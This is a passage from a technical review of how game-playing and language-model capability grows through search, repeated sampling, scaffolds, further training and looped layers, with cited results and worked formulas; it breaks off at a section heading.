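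Search leaves the network's own single-pass play as it was. A user who can also train the network can change that, by treating the moves chosen after a long search as examples for the network to imitate. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced this method as expert iteration. The search is the "expert" and the network is the "apprentice". One round works as follows:

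1. The current network plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The search analyses each position and records how it divided its visits among the moves.
3. A new network trains to predict those divisions from the position alone.
4. The new network replaces the old one inside the search, which makes the search stronger, and the next round begins.

The training target contains more information than the final move. If the search spends 60% of its visits on one move and 30% on another, the network learns that the second was nearly as good. In Hex, networks trained on these proportions were about 50 Elo stronger than networks trained only on the chosen move, even though both predicted the search's choice about equally often.

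The first expert in the Hex experiments was a plain tree search with no network, which used 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. A network trained on its analyses won 87 of 162 games against it using a single forward pass per move. When Anthony, Tian and Barber put this network inside the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search, while doubling the original search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. In later rounds, networks without search comfortably beat earlier versions of the full search.

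AlphaGo Zero used the same idea, which Silver and colleagues developed independently. Its network trained to minimize

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the actual result of the game, *v* is the network's prediction of it, **π** is the set of move probabilities from the search, and **p** is the network's own set. The first term trains the network to evaluate positions, the second trains it to predict the move probabilities its search will produce, and the last discourages large weights. Within 36 hours of starting from random play, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero using 1,600 simulations per move overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

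Training can considerably raise the limit on how well a network plays in a single pass. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes chess networks that play at up to human master strength with almost no search, the strongest of them trained to match the visit counts of Leela's searches. It adds that such ratings depend on the opponent pool and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

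Search adds less as the network learns what the search finds. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues tested three networks from a single training run in 9×9 Hex. Tree search added 481 Elo early in training, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. The exact decline is uncertain because each figure comes from a separate tournament and a strong player has little room to improve in such a small game. In Go, a harder game, AlphaGo Zero was still 2,130 Elo stronger with search than without it after 40 days of training its network to match its own searches. A single pass of the network therefore lacked much of the benefit of search.

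Expert iteration can also stall. When Braun continued training late in the project, the average rating with a 64-visit search rose by only 3 points over 9.2 hours. Braun thinks a substantial improvement would need a change such as a larger network or deeper searches during self-play. The network's fixed depth could be one reason for such plateaus, though the experiments don't separate it from other possible causes.

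### What games supply

Chess has exact rules, so a program can compute the position after any move without error, as many times as needed. It can also list every reply the opponent could make, and each finished game has an undisputed result. Someone using a language model to choose between two emails to a client has none of this. The model can predict the client's reply, but in a search ten exchanges deep, each prediction would depend on earlier ones that might be wrong, and an imperfect checker could steer the search toward answers that only look good.

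Tree search also has to visit the same positions repeatedly to get useful averages, which is hard when there are too many options. Ota and colleagues counted about 42 legal moves per position in 9×9 Go and fewer than ten in a small version of chess. A language model chooses each token from many thousands, so a wrapper usually has to search over larger units, such as whole steps or whole solutions.

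Unclear game results can harm training, as they did in an earlier version of Braun's system. To save computation, that version searched the late stages of long games less deeply and left them out of the main training data. The network became poor at finishing games it was winning, and many games hit the move limit without a result. The system labelled these games with estimates from a shallow search, and training on those labels made the network even worse. At the worst point, around 30% of games reached the limit and more than a third of new training positions had an estimated result. Play recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions, used a full search for the estimates and made several other changes.

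Some tasks outside games do have exact rules and a reliable test of success. For instance, a computer can check every step of a formal proof or test whether a new algorithm is faster. Ota and colleagues note that AlphaZero-style search is already widely used to find mathematical proofs and discover algorithms.

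## Language models: adding samples, tokens and agent loops without retraining

A programmer who wants a function from a language model can ask for a hundred versions, run each one against a set of tests, and keep a version that passes. This method, repeated sampling with a checker, has three steps:

1. Send the model the same problem *N* times, with enough randomness that the answers vary.
2. Run a checker on each answer. It might be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another language model acting as a judge.
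3. Submit one of the answers that the checker accepts.

This works only if at least one answer is right and the checker picks it out. For each of 128 mathematics problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used 10,000 stored answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. With enough samples, at least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

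The share of problems with a right answer also grew more slowly than the pass@k formula would suggest. A single attempt succeeded 27% of the time on average, so if every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Thousands of samples produced right answers to most of those 44, but some may have been lucky guesses, since the answers are often short numbers.

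### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

Suppose one attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a fraction *τ* of right answers and a fraction *f* of wrong ones. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the wrapper picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar proves that its chance of success is

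$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right)$$

As *N* grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Ten samples raise success from 2% to about 15%, and a hundred raise it to 29%, the ceiling. With a perfect checker, a hundred samples would give 87%.

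In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out that software tests and model judges let some wrong answers through, so a user who resamples until something passes may still get a wrong answer. They also found that more accurate models tend to have more of their wrong programs accepted. Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models on a set of programming problems. The share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably closer to working code, so simple tests miss them. With checkers that give a score, raising the passing threshold for the stronger model removed the difference, but pass/fail tests have no threshold to raise.

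Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment left the success rate on those problems almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidate answers.

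A checker can lower the score when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an agent that submitted its only attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Withholding attempts that a model judge rated below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to submit instead.

### Voting and recombining answers

Majority voting needs no checker, because the wrapper submits whichever of the *N* answers is most common. It suits tasks where correct answers match exactly, such as calculations and multiple-choice questions, but not programming, since two correct programs are rarely identical. Voting also reinforces any mistake that most runs share, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

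Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, let the model combine its answers instead of just counting them:

1. The model writes *N* separate solutions to the problem.
2. The wrapper draws *K* of them at random, shows them to the model along with the problem, and asks for one improved solution. It does this *N* times, with a new draw each time.
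3. The *N* new solutions replace the old ones, and the wrapper repeats the previous step for a set number of rounds.
4. The wrapper submits one solution at random from the final set.

A solution that ends in a wrong answer may still contain a correct intermediate step, which the model can reuse. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with about four billion parameters, using 16 solutions, draws of four and ten rounds. These are the percentages of problems solved on two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), a programming benchmark and a test of graduate-level knowledge:

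| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Sampling, with the model checking its own answers | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| Repeated revision of one answer | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority voting | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

Self-aggregation, voting and self-checking were each allowed about 160 calls per problem, while repeated revision was allowed only about ten. With self-aggregation, the small model matched and in some cases beat DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (high), two larger reasoning models running without a wrapper. The gain was smallest on the knowledge test, perhaps because recombining the model's outputs can't supply a fact it never learned.

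The method seems to work mainly by spreading good solutions that are already in the first set. On the mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of the *N* solutions was right stayed roughly level from round to round, while the solutions' average accuracy rose toward it. On the programming problems that chance fell by 6 to 8%, so the rounds lost some correct programs. A larger first set is more likely to contain a correct solution, but good solutions then take more rounds to spread.

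Self-aggregation also works on a model that users can only query. Ten rounds of it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%. This was higher than the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost. Google's service shows only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the wrapper had to combine those.

As with tree search in Hex, a wrapper may add less to a better-trained model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a wrapper that fuses four samples into one answer. The wrapper raised the average score of the open model Qwen3.5-397B by 6.1 points, but by only 2.0 points after the developers had trained the model further. The further-trained model scored 71.9 with one sample, slightly more than the original with four (71.2).

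### A million steps without an error

Self-aggregation gives the whole problem to every call. Task decomposition gives each call only a small piece. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, recount that the leading reasoning models of the time, when asked for the full list of moves, usually succeeded with five or six disks and then failed completely as the number grew. They set out to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model gpt-4.1-mini. For each move, their wrapper does the following:

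1. It gives the model the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks.
2. The model returns the next move and the positions that result from it.
3. The wrapper discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
4. It keeps sampling until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new positions to the next call.

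If each vote is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes completes all *s* steps with probability

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, the chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero for *k* = 1, about 35% for *k* = 2 and 99.9% for *k* = 3. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would not need a much larger lead.

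The system made every move correctly. Each move needed at least three valid votes, so the run took more than three million calls, but few moves needed many more than three votes. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate and the total cost of using it. Some reasoning models made fewer errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars cheaper for the whole task than the other commercial models they considered.

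Errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. When the wrapper accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than expected by chance. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors.

In each call, the model reads the state of the puzzle as text and writes the next state. This resembles Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, but uses a model trained for other purposes. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that, under a standard conjecture, a scaffold that simulates a search procedure can solve problems that no model of the same size can solve with a short chain of thought.

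The experiment removed a limit on length, but every prompt included the strategy, so the model did not have to work out what to do. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the result in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as execution of a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. In a preliminary version, the model proposed its own ways of splitting up a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Someone who doesn't know how to divide a task into steps the model can do would have to rely on that less developed method.

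### Answering without written reasoning

Researchers can also measure what written steps contribute by removing them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 91% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Without reasoning, adding meaningless filler after the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the score to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had about the same effect.

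Filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute, and the final position can attend to all of them. These computations run in parallel through the same layers, so filler adds computation without adding depth. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler before the question doesn't help, which fits this account because those positions can't attend to the question. Changing how the prompt described the extra space to think made almost no difference for Opus 4.5, so that description probably doesn't explain its better answers.

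Earlier tests found no benefit from filler tokens for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and mixed results for GPT-4. A wrapper that doesn't help one generation of models may therefore help a later one. *Reading Between the Dots* also reports the effect in an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, which was instructed to write the filler itself and did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

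The gains from filler are not reliable across tasks. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the effect of filler on Qwen3-235B's multiplication depended on the type of filler and on how many solved examples preceded the problem. The types that were most harmful without examples were the most helpful with five or ten. On a multi-step arithmetic task, where the model scored close to zero, no type of filler helped.

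In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the safety organization Redwood Research, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks with no chain of thought. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time a person needs for each question. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, which was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, but the 95% interval for the doubling time is wide, at 167 to 691 days.

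Another language model estimated some of the human times, and the benchmarks include some factual recall, which takes little reasoning. Ward and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, since reasoning models are not used to answering immediately and better prompts might help. They compare it with an earlier estimate that the time horizon on software tasks, where models can reason in writing, doubles every 182 days. They conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. The depth of frontier models has changed little in that period, so the slower growth without written reasoning probably comes more from wider networks and better training than from extra layers.

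### Comparing agent scaffolds

An agent can write down its reasoning, use tools and read the results, so its scaffold controls much more than the number of samples. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, tested whether commercial coding agents get better performance from a model than METR's two usual general scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a basic agent loop. In the second, Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

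With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary result. METR notes that people usually work alongside these products, whereas its tasks ran without anyone to consult. It also notes that its adaptations of the products were rough.

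This is evidence that competently built agent loops perform about equally well for those two models. The comparison doesn't measure how much a loop improves on a single answer, because every scaffold in it let the model act repeatedly and use millions of tokens.

The gaps were much larger in other comparisons. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on one benchmark with a scaffold designed for software work and 34% with a general one, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own agent kit than in a general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios.

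*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a more careful test because its design and predictions were on record before the experiment. It ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026), a later paper on scaffolds for small models. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold was wrong. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. The multi-agent scaffold outperformed ReAct on those tasks with Anthropic models but not with Google or OpenAI models, so the result may reflect how Anthropic trains its models.

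These findings are compatible if a poorly matched scaffold can greatly reduce a model's performance while several good ones perform about equally. The figures for software tasks in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) are consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about a hundred lines of Python and 77.6% with a much larger system. Those figures come from separate reports, so factors other than the scaffold may have differed.

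A model can get the same score with two scaffolds but solve different tasks with each. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds on a 39-task benchmark, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It therefore solved six tasks with each scaffold that it failed with the other, and 38 of the 39 with at least one. Some of that difference could be luck, since two runs with the same scaffold can also differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise found that the choice of scaffold can strongly affect results on individual tasks without making one scaffold better overall. An evaluator who tries only one scaffold may record a failure on a task that the same model can do with another.

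The scaffold can also contribute abilities of its own. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini improved more with wrappers written by stronger models than with wrappers it wrote itself. The best wrappers extracted the structure of a problem and solved parts of it with ordinary code, so some of the improvement is due to the program and its author.

### Converting gains into training compute

To compare such different methods, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the enhancement as a model trained with compute *C′* does without it, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement was worth five times the training compute on that benchmark. They did no experiments of their own and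 worked from published results, often getting only a lower bound. Their estimates include these:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible solutions | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
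| 100 samples rated by a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and they warned that a gain on one benchmark is narrower than the general improvement that more training brings. They expected researchers to keep finding and combining enhancements. Self-aggregation and the million-step system support that prediction.

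The 2023 figures probably overstate what a user can gain today from simple prompting, and may understate the gain from a large budget of extra calls. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that standard tools and prompting methods are now so widely used that adding them no longer changes what people should expect of a model. Asking a current reasoning model to think step by step, for instance, gains little because it already does so. Goemans and colleagues also explain that extra computation at run time did not help early models much, and that reinforcement learning has since made models better at using it.

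## Further training that lengthens reasoning or deepens the network

Some models reason briefly only because nobody trained them to reason at length. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, solved 8 of the 30 problems in that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest training that would get it to reason for longer and more accurately. They used 1,000 worked examples, which they chose as follows:

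1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
2. They removed badly formatted examples, then any question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or its 7B version could already solve.
3. They drew questions from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning, until they had 1,000. This total includes 384 from sources they trusted enough to skip the difficulty filter.

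The model then learned to predict each next token in these examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. Only 53.6% of the example answers were correct, which Muennighoff and colleagues accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain, while training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results on the AIME.

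They also controlled the length of the reasoning with a small wrapper called budget forcing. The trained model writes a special marker between its reasoning and its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the wrapper inserts this marker early. To lengthen it, the wrapper blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model keeps reasoning. In one example, the model counted two *r*'s in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

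These are the percentages of correct answers on the AIME, a broader set of competition problems and a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After training | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| After training, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
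| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The rise from 50% to 57% on the AIME is only two more problems out of 30, so the evidence that training helps is much stronger than the evidence that adding "Wait" does. The benefit of adding the word also levelled off after six uses, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. On these problems, a few processor-hours of training improved results more than taking a majority vote among up to 64 of the original model's answers.

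The result doesn't show whether the original model already had the ability. The examples came from a stronger reasoning model, so they could have supplied new methods as well as the habit of writing more. (Copying a model by training on its reasoning is the subject of a later section.)

### Steering a base model

One way to look for a suppressed ability is to leave a model's weights alone and adjust its internal activity while it writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this with nine pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version that had learned to reason at length. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, four from distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, from both. The method has three steps:

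1. Sort the sentences that the reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds of step, using a small network trained on the model's internal activations.
2. For each kind, find a direction in the base model's activations that pushes it toward writing that kind of step.
3. Have both models predict each next token. Where they disagree, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a kind of step, and add the matching direction to the base model's activations before it writes the token.

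If the steered base model performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, it must already have been able to carry out most of the steps. These are some of the scores on MATH500:

| Base model | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
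| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base models and the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%. For the reinforcement-learning pairs, the program steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. In two of those pairs, steering with random directions instead of the learned ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

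Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. If so, much of the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning was already present but suppressed in the base model, while much of the distilled models' advantage was absent from it. The claim about reinforcement learning is better supported. The claim about distillation relies on a failure to steer the model, which, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, could also mean that the search for directions was too weak.

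The base model did not reach the 76% alone, because the reasoning model ran alongside it throughout and determined when to steer it. The two smallest pairs also raised the average considerably. For the 7B and 32B models on the two harder tests, steering recovered only about half the gap.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A higher score after training could mean that the model has discovered new methods, as many people expected language models to do after AlphaGo Zero's success with self-play, or that it more often finds solutions it could already produce.

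Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model can't exceed 50% because it never solves B. The trained model is therefore better for a single attempt, but the base model is better when it's possible to sample many answers and check them reliably.

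Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

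To check whether the base models' successes after many attempts were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that one base model solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The team also found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which fits the steering results.

Other experiments have had different results. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that its 7B model solved fewer AIME problems than its base model when both were given many attempts, but its 32B model never fell behind. On a logic puzzle that was probably rarer in the original training data, both sizes solved more problems than their base models. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Yue and colleagues found that 32B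 base models overtook their trained versions under other training recipes. Results on this measure also depend on the sampling settings.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined how token budgets affect the comparison. The study covers 20 publicly released models trained by reinforcement learning, each tested against the model it started from, with eight answers per problem. Yang divides the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

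$$\Delta\,\text{pass@}1 = \text{finishing} + \text{reliability} + \text{reach}$$

Finishing is the change that comes from completing more or fewer answers before the tokens run out. Reliability is the change in how often a completed answer is right. Reach is the number of successes the further-trained model has on problems where the starting model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the same count with the two models swapped. The subtraction is needed because either model can fail eight times by chance on a problem it sometimes solves.

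With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models often ran out of tokens before finishing, and the change in finishing made up 82% of the combined change in finishing and reliability. Yang then gave the starting model 64,000 tokens for the problems on which training had helped at 4,000. Its score on them rose from 44% to 80%, higher than the trained model's 68% at 4,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

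Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five held up. However, all the starting models could already reason at length, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. Yang also cites a report that prolonged training widens the set of problems a model can solve.

Which side is right may not matter much to a user without a reliable checker. Training that makes a rare correct answer common gives that user something they could not get before, even if the model already had the ability.

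### The cost of finding rare solutions

Reinforcement learning can only reward a solution that the model produces at least once. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, restate a lower bound on this cost that Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi proved in 2025. It compares the base model, π<sub>ref</sub>, with the best model that training could reach, π*, through the ratio

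$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of writing answer *y* to problem *x*. Training usually includes a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the base model. If *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible reward, the number of answers that the training must sample is at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

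Suppose the base model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts and the ideal trained model writes one almost every time. Then *C* is about a million. With a maximum reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.05, the second term is about 485 million, so *C* is the smaller term and the bound is on the order of a million samples. Someone with a perfect checker would need about as many samples to find the proof without any training. However, the wrapper has to draw that many for every such problem, while training draws them only once.

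Like most lower bounds, this one applies to hard cases, and a particular problem may be much easier. Starting with simpler problems could help if each stage makes success at the next more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

Yuan and Xie instead changed the model's input. A Go program chooses its move from the current board, but a language model usually works from a record of everything it has written so far. Many records can lead to the same board, and the model has to learn that they are equivalent. In a toy task with ten steps and two choices at each, a small network given its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 training steps. One given only its past choices still failed after 800,000.

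They then trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle. One received the starting board and the moves so far, while the other received the current board, which a second model updated after each move at test time. Both had brief supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each version solved at least once in 128 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

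| Puzzle | List of moves, before | List of moves, after | Current board, before | Current board, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 4 | 28 | 81 |
| Futoshiki | 5 | 7 | 11 | 85 |

When the model had the list of moves, reinforcement learning barely increased the number of puzzles it could solve, and in Sokoban reduced it, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the model had the current board, training let it solve far more puzzles in two of the three games. On Futoshiki boards harder than those used in training, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 0% to 53%.

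This is good evidence that the ceiling Yue and colleagues found is not a fixed property of reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that the model gained an entirely new ability. Yuan and Xie did not let the model write any reasoning, because it would otherwise have predicted future boards in its text, so some of the skill may already have been available through a chain of thought. The second model also handled part of the task by tracking the board.

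A user can do something similar whenever a program can record the task's state, such as the current version of a piece of software. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement learning creates abilities when search, interaction or new information changes which solutions the model tries. Otherwise, it mostly increases how often the model produces solutions it could already reach.

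### Looping a block of layers

All the training so far leaves the network's depth unchanged. Someone who holds the weights can change that too, by sending the model's internal state through some of its layers several times. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three open models of about one billion parameters in this way. They divided each network into three parts: a prelude *P* that reads the text, a block *R* that repeats, and a coda *C* that produces the output. For a text *x* and *r* loops, the model computes

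$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> is random noise, and *p* gives the probabilities for the next token. Each loop receives the prelude's output *e*, so the original text stays available however many times the block runs.

One of the models, TinyLlama, has 22 layers. McLeish and colleagues kept 16 of them, with four in the prelude, eight in the looped block and four in the coda. With 32 loops, the state passes through 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 layers in sequence, twelve times the original depth, although the converted model has fewer parameters. The theoretical limits on constant-depth networks still apply if the number of loops stays fixed, but would not if it could grow with the length of the input.

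The layers did not originally learn to take their own output as input, so the model needs further training in its looped form. McLeish and colleagues varied the number of loops during this training and gradually raised the average, which saved computation. Removing layers had also damaged the model's general language skills. To repair these skills, the researchers first trained the model on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, which they call healing, and then on 26 billion tokens of mixed general and mathematical data.

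These are the results for TinyLlama trained with an average of four loops. The first two tests cover general knowledge and the last two cover mathematics.

| Version | Loops at test time | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original depth, no healing | – | 61.2 | 45.1 | 46.2 | 14.4 |
| Original depth, with healing | – | 62.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| Looped, no healing | 32 | 52.7 | 39.4 | 52.0 | 14.5 |
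| Looped, with healing | 1 | 52.7 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 9.7 |
| Looped, with healing | 32 | 65.2 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 14.2 |

With healing, the looped model gained about six points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and kept its general skills. On the harder MATH problems, it did about as well as the best version with the original depth. Going from one loop to 32 nearly doubled the GSM8K score, but much of that rise only made up for the converted model's weakness at a single loop.

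In separate runs on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, the looped models did better for the same training compute than the original networks, whose accuracy levelled off. That training slightly reduced scores on tests that need little reasoning.

The 52 billion tokens in the two phases are less than 2% of the three trillion that TinyLlama's developers used. Each token takes about 1.8 times the computation, because four loops mean running 40 layers instead of 22. Starting from existing weights also takes much less training than building a looped model from scratch. In a test with layers from Llama-3.2-1B, McLeish and colleagues estimated that a randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to match the one built from those layers. They have not shown that the method works on much larger models, or that extra loops let a model solve harder problems than those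 in its training.

### One skill at two training budgets

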